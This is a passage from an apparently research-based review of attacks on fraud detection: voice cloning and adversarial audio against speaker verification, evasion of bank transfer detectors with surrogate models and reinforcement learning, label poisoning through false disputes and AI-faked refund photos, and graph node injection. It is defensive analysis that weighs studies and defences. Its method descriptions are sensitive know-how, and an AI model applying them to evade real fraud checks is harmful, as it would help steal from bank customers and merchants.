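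This works well when the attacker has full access to both models. Kamel and colleagues report that a method by Gomez-Alanis and colleagues (2022) raised the equal error rate by 27 to 51 percentage points while preserving the speaker's identity. Black-box attacks also have high success rates. One alters only the silences and background noise, which some checks rely on, and succeeds more than 80% of the time. Another trains an imitation of the check and succeeds more than 90% of the time. Kamel and colleagues' own attack passed combined defences 82% of the time by altering parts of the spectrum that people can't hear. They acknowledge that compression or a telephone line may remove those parts, so the attack may succeed less often against a bank's phone service.

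ASVspoof 5 is a broader test because the attackers didn't know which systems the teams would build. They tuned their voice clones against surrogate speaker verifiers and synthetic-speech detectors. Seven of the 16 final attacks also added an adversarial filter, which makes the same kind of change to every recording. One filter, Malafide, is meant to hide signs of synthesis from the detector. Another, Malacopula, moves the voice closer to the victim's voiceprint.

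Both filters made attacks harder to stop for typical entries that used no outside data. But in the detection track, the best of these entries detected two of the voice-clone attacks more easily with Malacopula than without it, so a filter can leave traces of its own. With pre-trained models, adversarial attacks were still generally harder to detect than ordinary clones, but by a much smaller margin.

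Combining speaker verification and the spoofing check in a single network has not solved the problem. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) trains one model to tell apart the claimed speaker, other people and fake speech. On ASVspoof 5, the model's scores for six of the adversarial attacks overlapped with its scores for real people. The researchers suggest that these attacks may weaken the usual traces of synthesis or add cues that resemble a speaker's identity.

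### Is cloning the more mature threat?

Kamel and colleagues argue that voice cloning is the more mature threat because it needs no access to the model, whereas adversarial changes to audio usually require access and often fail when the audio is played through a speaker. They rate cloning as highly feasible in practice and adversarial attacks as much less so, with a rating of low.

The argument about access is convincing. Hong and colleagues' voice clones passed a strict verifier up to 83% of the time without using any information about it. Adversarial attacks reached similar rates only with the model's parameters, thousands of scored queries or a resource-intensive set of surrogate models.

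The argument about playback is weaker. Kamel and colleagues reason, plausibly, that clones survive a loudspeaker because they reproduce broad features of the voice. But Hong and colleagues supplied their clones as files, and the telephone track of ASVspoof 5 didn't use a loudspeaker either, so neither test measured this advantage. Some adversarial attacks have also worked well in real rooms. Kamel and colleagues took their figures from studies with different models and data, and did not rerun the attacks under common conditions. The frauds they list in their introduction deceived people rather than voice checks.

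How much easier cloning is also depends on the defence. A good clone may be enough against a verifier with no check for cloned speech, or with an outdated one. If the check detects most clones, the attacker also has to optimise the audio. He then again needs queries or a good surrogate model, and his changes must be small enough to go unnoticed but strong enough to survive the phone line.

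## How can a fraudulent transaction be made to look normal?

A thief who sends a bank transfer can set only a few fields, whereas an attacker who manipulates audio can change any of the thousands of samples in a recording. The thief has to choose values for those fields that make the aggregated features look ordinary.

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues simulated a thief who could freely choose only the amount and time of each transfer. The money had to go to an account the thief could collect from, and the customer had never paid that account before. Four of the six detectors they tested used 33 features for each transfer, 26 of them from the customer's history.

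### Stealing as much as possible without an alert

If the thief plans k transfers r₁ to r_k, with amounts a₁ to a_k, his problem is:

maximise a₁ + … + a_k, subject to s(φ(rᵢ, Hᵢ)) ≤ τ for every i, with every rᵢ valid

Hᵢ is the customer's history just before transfer i, including the thief's earlier transfers. The function φ computes the features, s is the model's score, and τ is the alert threshold. A valid transfer is one the bank's software would process, with a positive amount and enough money in the account.

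Suppose a customer has made three transfers in the past month, of 400, 500 and 600 euros, and a thief wants to take 1,500 euros. A single transfer would be 1,000 euros above her average. Three transfers of 500 euros would match the average, but three in one day would be unusual for someone who makes about one every ten days. Spreading them over several weeks would lower the daily count but give her more time to notice.

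A method designed for images would change the features directly, and might produce a thirty-day count of 4 payments, a mean of 500 euros and a sum of 1,200 euros, which no set of payments can have. Researchers therefore either start with possible payments and compute the features from them, or change the features under rules meant to keep them consistent with possible payments.

### Testing transfers on a surrogate

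In an attack by Carminati and colleagues, the thief reads a month of the victim's transactions, for instance through malware on her device, and a program proposes transfers with various amounts and times. The program computes each transfer's features from her history and scores it with a surrogate detector trained on other bank data. The thief submits only the transfers that the surrogate accepts. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack that also disguised frauds as the victim's normal behaviour.

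The 2020 study used 470,801 transfers from 2014–15 to train and test the detectors, and 548,833 transfers from 2012–13 to train the least-informed attacker's surrogate model. All were real, legitimate transfers from one banking group. The researchers added synthetic frauds for training and set each detector to flag the most suspicious 1% of transfers, roughly as many as a bank's staff could inspect.

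| Detector | Ordinary synthetic frauds missed | Attack transfers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 4% | 60–63% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% |
| Active learning, which uses analysts' feedback | 10% | 54–84% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | 54% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer, a system in use at the bank | 89% | 75–95% |

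The attack greatly weakened the detectors that had worked well before. Its success against Banksealer is much weaker evidence of the attack's strength, because Banksealer already missed most ordinary frauds in the test. The bank's analysts had set it mainly to flag transfers from abroad, and the simulated thief connected from within the country.

The percentages in the last column cover only the transfers that the surrogate accepted, which were 50% to 71% of those the thief had planned. They also make the attack look safer for the thief than it was, because he had to avoid detection on every transfer. When he planned 20 transfers of 2,500 euros per victim, the random forest missed 63% of those he submitted but caught at least one from 93% of the victims. When he planned five transfers of 15,000 euros, it caught at least one from 68% of them.

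Fewer, larger transfers seem to have brought in more money. The total losses are hard to compare because the plan with small transfers had an overall target of 4 million euros and the plan with large ones 24 million, although the paper describes the totals as equal. Against the random forest, the least-informed thief stole about 8,100 euros per victim with small transfers and about 25,300 with large ones.

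Partial knowledge of the detector helped little. A thief who knew how the bank computed its features got 52% to 65% of his transfers past the random forest, about the same as one who did not. A thief with full knowledge could test each transfer on an exact copy of the detector and was never caught. But he did not always steal more, because he was also more cautious. When the transfers were large, he submitted only about a third of those he had planned and stole 7.7 million euros, slightly less than the 8.1 million that the least-informed thief stole against the same detector.

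### Adapting attacks designed for images

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted image attacks to fraud detection. Their attacks need only the model's outputs, so they also work on decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

One necessary change concerned the threshold. Attack software for images usually assumes that the model chooses the more probable of two classes, so it stops once the probability of fraud drops below 50%. Fraud detectors often use a much lower threshold because fraud is rare. If a bank flags everything above 5%, an attack that stops at 45% has achieved nothing. The same assumption is built into one of the methods they adapted, which searches for an altered transaction t′ close to the original fraud t:

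minimise ‖t′ − t‖² + r · max(log p₁(t′) − log p₀(t′), 0)

where p₁ and p₀ are the model's probabilities for fraud and non-fraud, and r balances the two terms. The second term falls to zero as soon as fraud is no more probable than non-fraud, so the search has no reason to continue. The researchers replaced this term and gave the attacks the detector's actual threshold.

They also prevented the attack from editing fields that the system sets itself, such as how much a loan applicant has borrowed in the past. Finally, they penalized the attack for changing fields that human investigators often check. It then changed up to 64% fewer of those fields.

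With these changes, the attack succeeded on every fraud the test model had originally caught. Against a deployed production system, the success rate was 13.6%. The attacker in this study has the training data and can build a surrogate model, but does not know the design of the real one. The 13.6% figure is therefore more useful for judging the risk from outsiders, though it is still a high estimate because it assumes access to the training data.

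Carminati and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried three image attacks for comparison. They assumed the attacker was an insider who could enter feature values directly into the bank's system. Two of the attacks fooled the model they were designed against at least 98% of the time, and the third did so 12% of the time, but only 9% to 16% of the altered transactions also fooled a different model. Their own method did much better on unfamiliar detectors. One likely reason is that it selects plausible transfers, whereas an image attack often stops just across one model's boundary, and another model's boundary may lie elsewhere.

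Hiding changes from investigators may also matter less than Cartella and colleagues assume. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue that a fraudster only needs to pass the automatic check, because people see just the few transactions it flags. This is convincing for ordinary bank transfers. Hiding the changes would help more if staff also review accepted transactions, or if the attack fails and the payment reaches a reviewer anyway.

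### Keeping the altered record possible

An attack that edits features needs rules about which combinations of values can exist. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of rule: the attacker cannot change certain fields, each field has its own permitted values, and some fields depend on others, as a total depends on its parts.

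Writing such rules by hand is slow, so Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, extract them from data automatically. Their system looks for denial constraints, which are statements that certain conditions never hold together. For payments, one might be:

not (count = 0 and sum > 0)

because a customer who has made no transfers cannot have a positive total. The system tolerates a few exceptions, so one faulty record doesn't eliminate a useful rule. It then changes the features to fool the model, and afterwards adjusts the result to satisfy the rules while trying to preserve the wrong answer. It also limits a cost that depends on how many features change and how far each moves relative to its usual spread.

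Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three data sets and two neural network designs, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model. They report that it produced rule-abiding records that fooled the model more often than earlier attacks did. When they used an older kind of automatically extracted rule that a previous study had tried, the first stage of their attack succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60.0% in that study. Validity rules therefore protect a model less than the previous study suggested, because a better attack can work within them.

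The paper's most realistic test involved phishing websites, so the success rates don't carry over directly to payments. A record that satisfies the extracted rules may also have features that no sequence of transfers could produce. The paper measures the attacker's effort by changes to the record, whereas a thief cares about the money he steals and the accounts he loses.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the rules affect the results. One of their data sets contains loans, where the monthly instalment has to follow from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

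instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the monthly instalment is about 332. If an attack changes the loan to 9,500 but not the instalment, the record is impossible and the lender's software can reject it. When the researchers ran an unrestricted attack and then discarded the impossible records, an average of 3.7 altered loans satisfied the rules and changed the model's decision. When they recalculated the instalment after every step of the attack, 2,071 did. Discarding impossible records at the end can therefore make a vulnerable model look safe.

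They then also locked the fields that an attacker could not edit. The next table shows the effect on a neural network, measured by PR-AUC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random ranking scores about the share of positive cases, which is 0.035 for the online payments.

| Data | No attack | Unrestricted attack | Main rules enforced | Rules enforced and fields locked |
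|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online card payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Loans, predicting default | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

For online card payments, locking the fields removed nearly all of the damage. On average, 4.3 valid records in a test set of about 11,800 still changed the verdict. Locking the fields made no difference for loans, probably because the model relied heavily on information that borrowers supply themselves. Loan default is a different problem from payment fraud, but the comparison suggests that a detector is safer if attackers can't edit its most useful features.

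These results also come from an attacker with full knowledge who makes only small changes to the features. Zeng and colleagues describe this limit as a stress test, not a thief's budget. A real thief might make larger changes if they were profitable, so the 0.412 is not a guarantee. The number of changed verdicts also includes any legitimate payments that the model newly flagged, so it may overstate the number of successful frauds.

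### Learning from accepted and rejected payments

A thief without a surrogate could learn by making payments and seeing which ones go through. FRAUD-RLA simulates this with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Lunghi and colleagues divide each payment's fields into those the attacker controls, those he can see but not change, and those he doesn't know, such as averages computed from the card's history. For the fields the attacker controls, the program picks random values around its current best guess. It receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 otherwise, then shifts its guesses towards values that worked.

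The program has to balance trying new values against repeating successful ones, because every test is also an attempted fraud. In an image attack, by contrast, the attacker can try thousands of versions in private and submit only the best.

The researchers tested FRAUD-RLA on simulated card payments and on a public set of about 250,000 real European card payments from 2013. The detectors were a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values. The baseline was an imitation attack that learns the typical range of each field from a sample of genuine payments. That sample gave the baseline an advantage, because FRAUD-RLA starts with no data.

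| Detector and payments | Features the attacker controls | Success over first 300 attempts | Success over first 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, simulated | All | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest, simulated | Payment fields only, history unknown | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, simulated | All | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network, simulated | Payment fields only, history unknown | 80% | 97% | 33% |
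| Random forest, real | A quarter, with half unknown | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Neural network, real | A quarter, with half unknown | 88% | 96% | 26% |

The rows with unknown history most closely match the situation of a thief who has just stolen a card. FRAUD-RLA was very effective against the neural network almost at once. It did no better than imitation against the random forest, where its success rate was only slightly above the 18% of ordinary frauds that the detector already missed. The paper's claim that FRAUD-RLA is the most effective attack on card fraud detection is therefore too broad.

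The results on real payments look worse for the random forest, but they are harder to interpret. The publishers of that data replaced the original fields with mathematical combinations of them to protect privacy. The researchers chose at random which of these combinations the attacker could control, but no one making a payment could set one directly.

### How close are the experiments to a real theft?

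No experiment here includes all three obstacles that Lunghi and colleagues described in 2023: few cards, delayed verdicts and histories that differ from card to card.

| Study | What the attacker alters | What he knows about the history | How he learns what will pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues, least-informed attacker | Amount and time of a transfer | One month of each victim's payments | Surrogate trained on the bank's older data |
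| Cartella and colleagues | Fields a user can edit | The detector's training data | Surrogate |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Features, within extracted rules | All feature values | Full knowledge of the model |
| Zeng and colleagues, strictest version | Features that are not locked | All feature values | Full knowledge of the model |
| FRAUD-RLA, history unknown | Payment fields | Nothing | Up to 4,000 payments with instant verdicts |

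Carminati and colleagues come closest to realistic payments, because every altered transaction begins as a transfer that someone could send. Their attack also avoids test payments, so delayed feedback matters little. But the thief must first infect each victim's device and obtain a set of bank transfers. Lunghi and colleagues point out that this is much harder than stealing a card, and that the attack may be difficult to repeat on many customers.

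FRAUD-RLA doesn't have those requirements, but it needs many cards. If each rejection blocks a card, a thief with a 24% success rate over 300 attempts would lose 228 cards. Against the neural network, he would lose only 60 over the same number of attempts. In the simulation, he also learns immediately whether each payment succeeded. Lunghi and colleagues leave delayed verdicts and fields that take categories instead of numbers to future work, and they say the attack isn't ready for use against a real system.

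Most of the studies also ignore the amount stolen when they measure success. FRAUD-RLA gives the same reward for an accepted payment of 5 euros as for one of 5,000. Cartella and colleagues look for the smallest change to an existing fraud, although a thief has no particular reason to stay close to his original plan. An attack that fools the model by reducing the amount from 5,000 euros to 50 loses the thief most of the money. Only Carminati and colleagues report how many euros the thief stole.

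Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data and set out eight criteria for judging how practical an attack is. These include whether the altered record is valid, whether it looks plausible to an expert, how many queries the attack needs, whether it works on other models and whether it accounts for defences. They warn that unconstrained methods borrowed from attacks on image models often produce unrealistic records. By these criteria, fraud research has improved most on validity. It still lacks suitable data, because few real fraud records are public, and remains weak on attacks adapted to a defence.

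Some recent studies still test unrealistic attacks. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) assumes an attacker can edit every field, and it enforces no rules between fields. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) tests whether card payments altered to fool a logistic regression also fool a random forest, but it trains both models on the same data, which makes the attack easier. Although high success rates in such tests are good evidence that a model can make mistakes, they are weak evidence that a thief could profit from them.

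### Training detectors on artificial frauds

Choosing a better detector limits the losses. In Carminati and colleagues' tests with full knowledge and large transfers, the thief stole 7.7 million euros when the detector was a random forest and 23.2 million when it was a logistic regression. FRAUD-RLA also did worse against random forests than against neural networks. However, the ranking of models can depend on whether invalid records count. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on online card payments, the neural network held up best against an unrestricted attack that used only the model's outputs, but XGBoost did best once they discarded the invalid records.

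Paladini and colleagues tested a defence against a version of the surrogate attack that continues while the detector is retrained. They took random legitimate transfers, changed the fields a thief could control, and ran the results through the detector. They then labelled the ones it missed as fraud and retrained the detector on them.

Against attackers with limited knowledge, the defence usually reduced the stolen amount by 32% to 96%, and it sometimes stopped the theft completely. It still reduced losses by 18% to 84% against an attacker who knew every detail of the system, including the defence itself. Few other defences have been tested against an attacker who was prepared for them. The active learning detector was an exception, as the defence reduced its losses less and sometimes increased them.

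Training detectors to catch the artificial frauds also raised false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. These frauds closely resemble genuine transfers, so a detector trained to catch them will probably flag more genuine ones too. If the rise is relative to the original number, which seems likely, a bank with 36 false alarms for every 9 frauds caught would have 41 to 66, and its precision would fall from 20% to between 12% and 18%. The extra false alarms would occur even when nobody is attacking, so whether the training is worthwhile depends on how common such attacks are.

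Zeng and colleagues tested adversarial training, which adds records altered by the attack to the training data. With the rules enforced and fields locked, it raised the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.412 to 0.453 on online card payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated ones. Clipping unusually large or small values made both results worse. The comparison doesn't give false alarm rates, so a bank can't tell how many more customers it would inconvenience.

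Paladini and colleagues found no significant benefit from standard adversarial training against their own attack, which builds frauds from plausible transfers. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' result, because they tested their model on the same kind of feature changes they had trained it on. Lunghi and colleagues noted in 2023 that adversarial training protects mainly against the attacks used in training.

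The FRAUD-RLA team is now studying whether a detector can learn to rely more on features that the attacker can't control or see. The results with locked fields suggest this could work, though a detector that ignores useful payment fields may miss more ordinary fraud. Features based on other people's records are an obvious candidate, provided attackers can't influence those records too.

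## Who decides what counts as fraud in the training data, and can that be abused?

A bank or shop labels a payment as fraud if a reviewer or the customer says so. After a waiting period, it labels all other payments as legitimate, although nobody has decided whether most of them were fraudulent. The training data therefore depends on which payments staff check, which customers complain and whether their complaints are honest.

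### Where the labels come from

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how investigators label European card payments. They phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and record each payment as fraudulent or genuine. If they confirm a fraud, they block the card and usually check its other recent payments, so one alert can produce several labels.

Customers create fraud labels by disputing payments they don't recognise. A dispute can lead to a chargeback, in which the card issuer returns the money to the customer. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft system in which every online purchase starts with its fraud flag set to "False". The flag changes only if a chargeback arrives, which can take up to 12 weeks. A model trained without the last 12 weeks of purchases misses the newest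 kinds of fraud, but including them means training on many frauds still marked "False".

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com (2021), gives typical delays. The table combines these with delays from the other two studies.

| Source of the label | Who decides | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Review of an alert | An investigator, often after calling the customer | Minutes to days |
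| Dispute or chargeback | The customer and the card issuer | Days to weeks, and up to 12 weeks at Microsoft |
| No complaint | Nobody | About a month for the card payments, 12 weeks at Microsoft |
| Automatic block | A model or a fixed rule | None, but the result is only a suspicion |

Tax and colleagues don't count blocked payments as labelled, because nobody finds out whether they were fraudulent. If a company treated its own blocks as confirmed fraud, each wrongly blocked customer would train the system to block similar customers.

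### Why most payments go unchecked

Suppose a bank uses a model with 94% recall and a 5% false positive rate to screen 10,000 transfers, 100 of which are fraudulent. The model flags 94 of the frauds and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate transfers. Only 94 of the 589 alerts, or 16%, are fraud, so reviewers check about six alerts for each fraud they find.

The 9,411 transfers without an alert contain the other six frauds. Finding one of them through random checks would take nearly 1,600 checks, so banks rarely try. Many can't review every alert. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed, on their industrial partner's advice, that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Their data averaged roughly 180,000 payments a day.

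The reviewed payments are a biased sample because the previous model chose them. In the example, 16% of them are frauds, compared with 1% of all transfers. A model trained only on these cases learns to separate frauds from legitimate payments that look suspicious, but its training data contains few ordinary payments. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' tests, such a model was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk, but it was better at picking the riskiest few than a model trained only on the delayed labels.

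The labels of unreviewed payments have the opposite bias, since missed frauds count as legitimate unless the victims complain. These errors don't average out as the bank collects more data, because they are concentrated in the kinds of fraud the current model handles worst.

A standard statistical correction gives each training example a weight based on how likely it was to enter the sample:

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

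Here s = 1 means that someone reviewed the payment, x stands for its features and y for its label. If reviewers check 1% of all payments, one with a 50% chance of review gets a weight of 0.02, and one with a 0.5% chance gets a weight of 2. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that this weighting made the alerts less precise. The payments most likely to be reviewed are also the most likely to be fraud, so the weighting reduced the influence of the most useful examples. It did work when they drew the sample at random from payments above 500 euros, because selection no longer depended on whether a payment was fraudulent.

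Reviewers' standards can also change. Li and colleagues report that banks and Microsoft's manual reviewers rejected more purchases when recently reported fraud rose. The reviewers had more trouble recognising fraud when fewer frauds reached them.

### How people can bend the labels

Some of the methods in this table are existing frauds, committed mainly to get money or goods, that leave a misleading record as a side effect. Others would be deliberate data poisoning.

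| Method | Effect on the records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing a genuine purchase | A legitimate payment becomes "fraud" | Observed, but without a measured effect on a model |
| Faking evidence for a refund | A false claim may pass as a genuine complaint | Observed, but without a measured effect on a model |
| Creating and abandoning accounts | Suspicious sign-ups become "legitimate" | Only proposed |
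| Paying for some orders to prepare for unpaid ones | Correctly labelled orders make later frauds look normal | Proposed for real orders, demonstrated on artificial data |
| Paying late or misleading customer support | A fraud becomes "legitimate" | Only proposed |

In a false dispute, known as friendly fraud, a customer receives a purchase and then asks the bank to reverse the payment. Suppose 20 customers in the example above do this and the bank believes them all. Even if the bank has also correctly labelled all 100 real frauds, one in six of its fraud labels is now wrong. The 20 payments were ordinary purchases, so a model that learns to treat them as fraud may flag more honest customers.

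*FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023), a study from Amazon's cloud business, suggests that legitimate cases labelled as fraud may be much less common than fraud labelled as legitimate, because customers can appeal. That is convincing for customers whom the company has wrongly blocked. It doesn't apply to friendly fraud, in which a customer falsely reports a legitimate purchase as fraud, because the customer profits from the wrong label and has no reason to correct it.

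Refund claims can also leave false records. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people. Of these, 17 had experience at merchants and 13 at platforms, with one person counted in both groups. Interviewees described buyers who used generative AI to add mould to photos of fruit or cracks to photos of shoes. Platforms often refund such claims without asking for the goods back, so nobody inspects the goods. One platform worker said claims of up to 20 yuan were mostly approved directly, and a merchant had found the same doctored photo used against four shops at once.

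If a platform records a refund claim backed by a fake photo as a faulty product, the buyer's history stays clean. This may help with the next claim, because some platforms approve refunds faster for customers they trust, although frequent refunds can trigger a manual review. Merchants struggle to correct the record. They can ask for a video from several angles, but one merchant said that customers mostly declined to film themselves opening a parcel. Proving that a photo is fake can cost more than the product is worth, so merchants often accept the loss.

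The interviews are good evidence that people submit fake proof to get refunds, but they can't show how often. Zhang and colleagues studied refund decisions rather than the training of fraud models. Fake proof could plausibly lead to wrong labels in training data, but the effect of those labels on later decisions is unknown.

Abandoned accounts are a more speculative risk. Tittelfitz points out that fraudsters may open many accounts while looking for details that get past a detector, then abandon the ones they don't need. These accounts look suspicious but are never used for anything that would justify closing them, so the company may label them legitimate. Fraudsters might even create such accounts deliberately to poison the data, though the paper gives no example of this.

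*Data poisoning in action*, a blog post by the security company F-Secure, describes an attack on an online shop whose model predicts whether customers will pay for their orders. The attacker first places and pays for orders with the same name, address and other details as the orders he plans not to pay for. After the next retraining, the model may associate those details with good customers. He really did pay for the early orders, so checking their labels wouldn't reveal the attack. F-Secure also suggests that the attacker could change existing labels by paying late or by telling customer support that the shop had misclassified a transaction.

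The order attack is only an illustration. F-Secure's experiment used 200 two-feature data points in two classes, all generated for the test, according to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*. An optimisation procedure calculated where to add poisoned points so that the model would misclassify one chosen point. This took 12 added points for a support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary between the classes, and 21 for logistic regression, which draws a straight one. F-Secure calls this a backdoor, although it involves no trigger.

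Damaging the whole model was harder. According to Help Net Security, 100 added points reduced the support vector machine's accuracy from 95% to 81.5%. Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 56% in that account and to 53% in F-Secure's. A flexible model can fit a few odd points without changing its other decisions, so it is easier to fool about one case but harder to damage overall.

These numbers are a poor guide to what would happen at a real shop. Twelve points are 6% of the original data, which would be 60,000 orders for a shop with a million. The attacker might need far fewer, since only orders similar to his own would matter much, but a test with two features can't show how many. The test also leaves out the cost of the paid orders. If a real attack succeeded, poisoned training data might not be the reason, because paying for orders also improves the account's history before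 any retraining.

### Using reviewed and delayed labels separately

If a company trains one model on all its labels, the few reviewed payments have little influence. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. They train one model on reviewed payments and another on delayed labels, then combine the two estimated probabilities of fraud:

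P = α · P_reviewed + (1 − α) · P_delayed

The 2017 study set α to 0.5 and tested the method on more than 75 million card payments. Its alerts were more precise than those of a model trained on the pooled labels. The researchers also joined payments from months that were far apart to simulate a sudden change in behaviour. Precision fell by 7.7% with the combined model and by 12.5% with a model trained only on delayed labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2018 study of which payments to send to reviewers, uses the same combination in one experiment.

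This is good evidence that separate models help with scarce and late labels, but the 2017 tests didn't include deliberately false ones. A false dispute about a payment that nobody reviewed would affect only the delayed model, which limits the damage. But half of the final score depends on a small set of reviewed cards, about 1,500 if reviewers check 100 a day for 15 days, so someone who deceives a reviewer could have more influence than under a pooled model.

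### Checking payments at random

Random checks can correct the bias that comes from letting the model choose what to review. Tax and colleagues describe a control group, in which a company approves a certain percentage of payments even if the model would have blocked them. Suppose the bank in the example blocks every transfer its model flags, except for a random 5%. It would let through about 29 flagged transfers, of which roughly five would be frauds. The bank would lose money on those five but discover about 25 legitimate transfers that it would otherwise have stopped.

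A control group doesn't help find the six frauds that the model missed, because the bank already approves those. Reviewers would have to check accepted transfers at random, and even 2,000 checks would find only one or two frauds on average. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider it unfeasible to ask investigators to check unsuspicious payments, because each check takes time away from a riskier case and investigators would ignore the requests. This is a strong objection to using random review to catch fraud, but occasional samples could still reveal a large blind spot, such as a type of fraud that makes up 1% of accepted payments.

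Tax and colleagues suggest a cheaper kind of exploration that favours payments where a mistake would cost little or where the model is uncertain. They present this as a research direction and give no results for fraud detection.

### Measuring errors when some labels are wrong

Wrong labels also distort a company's estimate of how well its model works. Suppose a model screens 9,000 legitimate accounts and 1,000 fraudulent ones, and wrongly flags 90 of the legitimate accounts, an actual false positive rate of 1%. If the company has mislabelled 300 of the frauds as legitimate and the model flags 210 of them, those 210 also count as false positives, and the apparent rate is 300 out of 9,300, or 3.2%. The company may then raise its threshold for flagging accounts to protect customers, and let more fraud through. Abandoned accounts could have this effect even if they barely changed what the model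 had learned.

Relabelling the accounts that the model considers most suspicious as fraud also relabels its false alarms, so the new labels confirm the model's mistakes. Tittelfitz proves that, among comparable methods with the same number of relabelling errors, this one underestimates the false positive rate the most. The study's alternative splits the training data into slices, trains a small model on each and uses their votes to decide which labels to change.

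| Data and true false positive rate | No correction | CleanLab, an existing tool | Votes by small models | Model relabels its own cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon accounts, 1% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Amazon accounts, 8% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Public card payment data, 1% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Voting worked very well on the public data, where Tittelfitz had relabeled 30% of the frauds as "legitimate". On Amazon's own data, where the wrong labels came from frauds discovered late, its estimate was close at 8% but far too low at 1%. A company that relied on the 0.2% figure would bother about five times as many legitimate customers as it expected.

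The method also requires a good estimate of the true fraud rate, which the company would have to get from past records or from experts who check a sample. And it assumes that every wrong label is a fraud marked as legitimate, so it can't correct for false disputes.

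## Can other people's records change a decision without retraining?

Some fraud detectors use other people's records, as well as the customer's own history, to score a payment. An attacker who can add or change those records can change the decision without waiting for the bank to retrain the model. This applies to graph neural networks, which use linked accounts; tabular foundation models, which use labelled examples supplied with each new case; and language models that read text written by outsiders.

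### Scoring an account by its neighbours

A graph neural network treats accounts as points, called nodes, and the payments between them as links. At each step, it updates the numbers it holds for an account by combining them with those of the linked accounts. A very simple version takes the average:

h′ᵥ = (hᵥ + Σ hᵤ) / (1 + n)

Here hᵥ is the account's own number, the hᵤ belong to its n neighbours, and h′ᵥ is the result.

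Suppose each account has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the bank investigates an account when the average score of that account and the accounts it deals with reaches 0.5. An account that receives stolen money scores 0.9, and the two accounts it deals with score 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the bank investigates. If the criminals open three ordinary-looking accounts that score 0.1 each and use them to exchange small payments with the first account, the average falls to 2.7 / 6 = 0.45, and the bank does not investigate.

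The same arithmetic could hurt an honest customer. If her account scores 0.1 and two accounts scoring 0.9 send her money, her average rises to 0.63. The attacks described below are meant only to hide fraud, so they don't show how easily someone could frame a customer this way.

Real graph neural networks keep a list of numbers for each account, combine it with the neighbours' lists using learned weights, and repeat the step. After two steps, an account's score also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, so an attacker can influence the score without dealing directly with the account.

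### Adding nodes to hide a group

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker may not have the permissions needed to alter existing records. Graph injection doesn't need them because it only adds new nodes and links. A survey of fake accounts on social networks, *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), describes one such attack that hides chosen accounts from a detector.

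Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add nodes to a graph to help a group of frauds evade detection. The attacker can see the graph and some of its fraud labels, and tests the new nodes on a basic graph network that stands in for the real detector. The targets are three fraud detectors that cope better than basic networks when fraudsters link themselves to honest neighbours. The table shows the share of frauds each detector missed before and after the attack.

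| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
| Spam reviews | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
| Medical insurance claims | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

Of these, the insurance claims are the closest to financial fraud, and the attack added only 2 to 12 percentage points there. The effect may have been smaller partly because the insurance graph is much less dense than the news graph. The researchers based the limit on new links on each graph's density, so each added node could have about six times as many links in the news graph as in the insurance graph.

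The choice of detector also mattered a great deal. When the surrogate and the target were both basic networks of the same type, the target missed 99% of insurance frauds, up from 28%. Under the same conditions, none of the three fraud detectors missed more than 35%.

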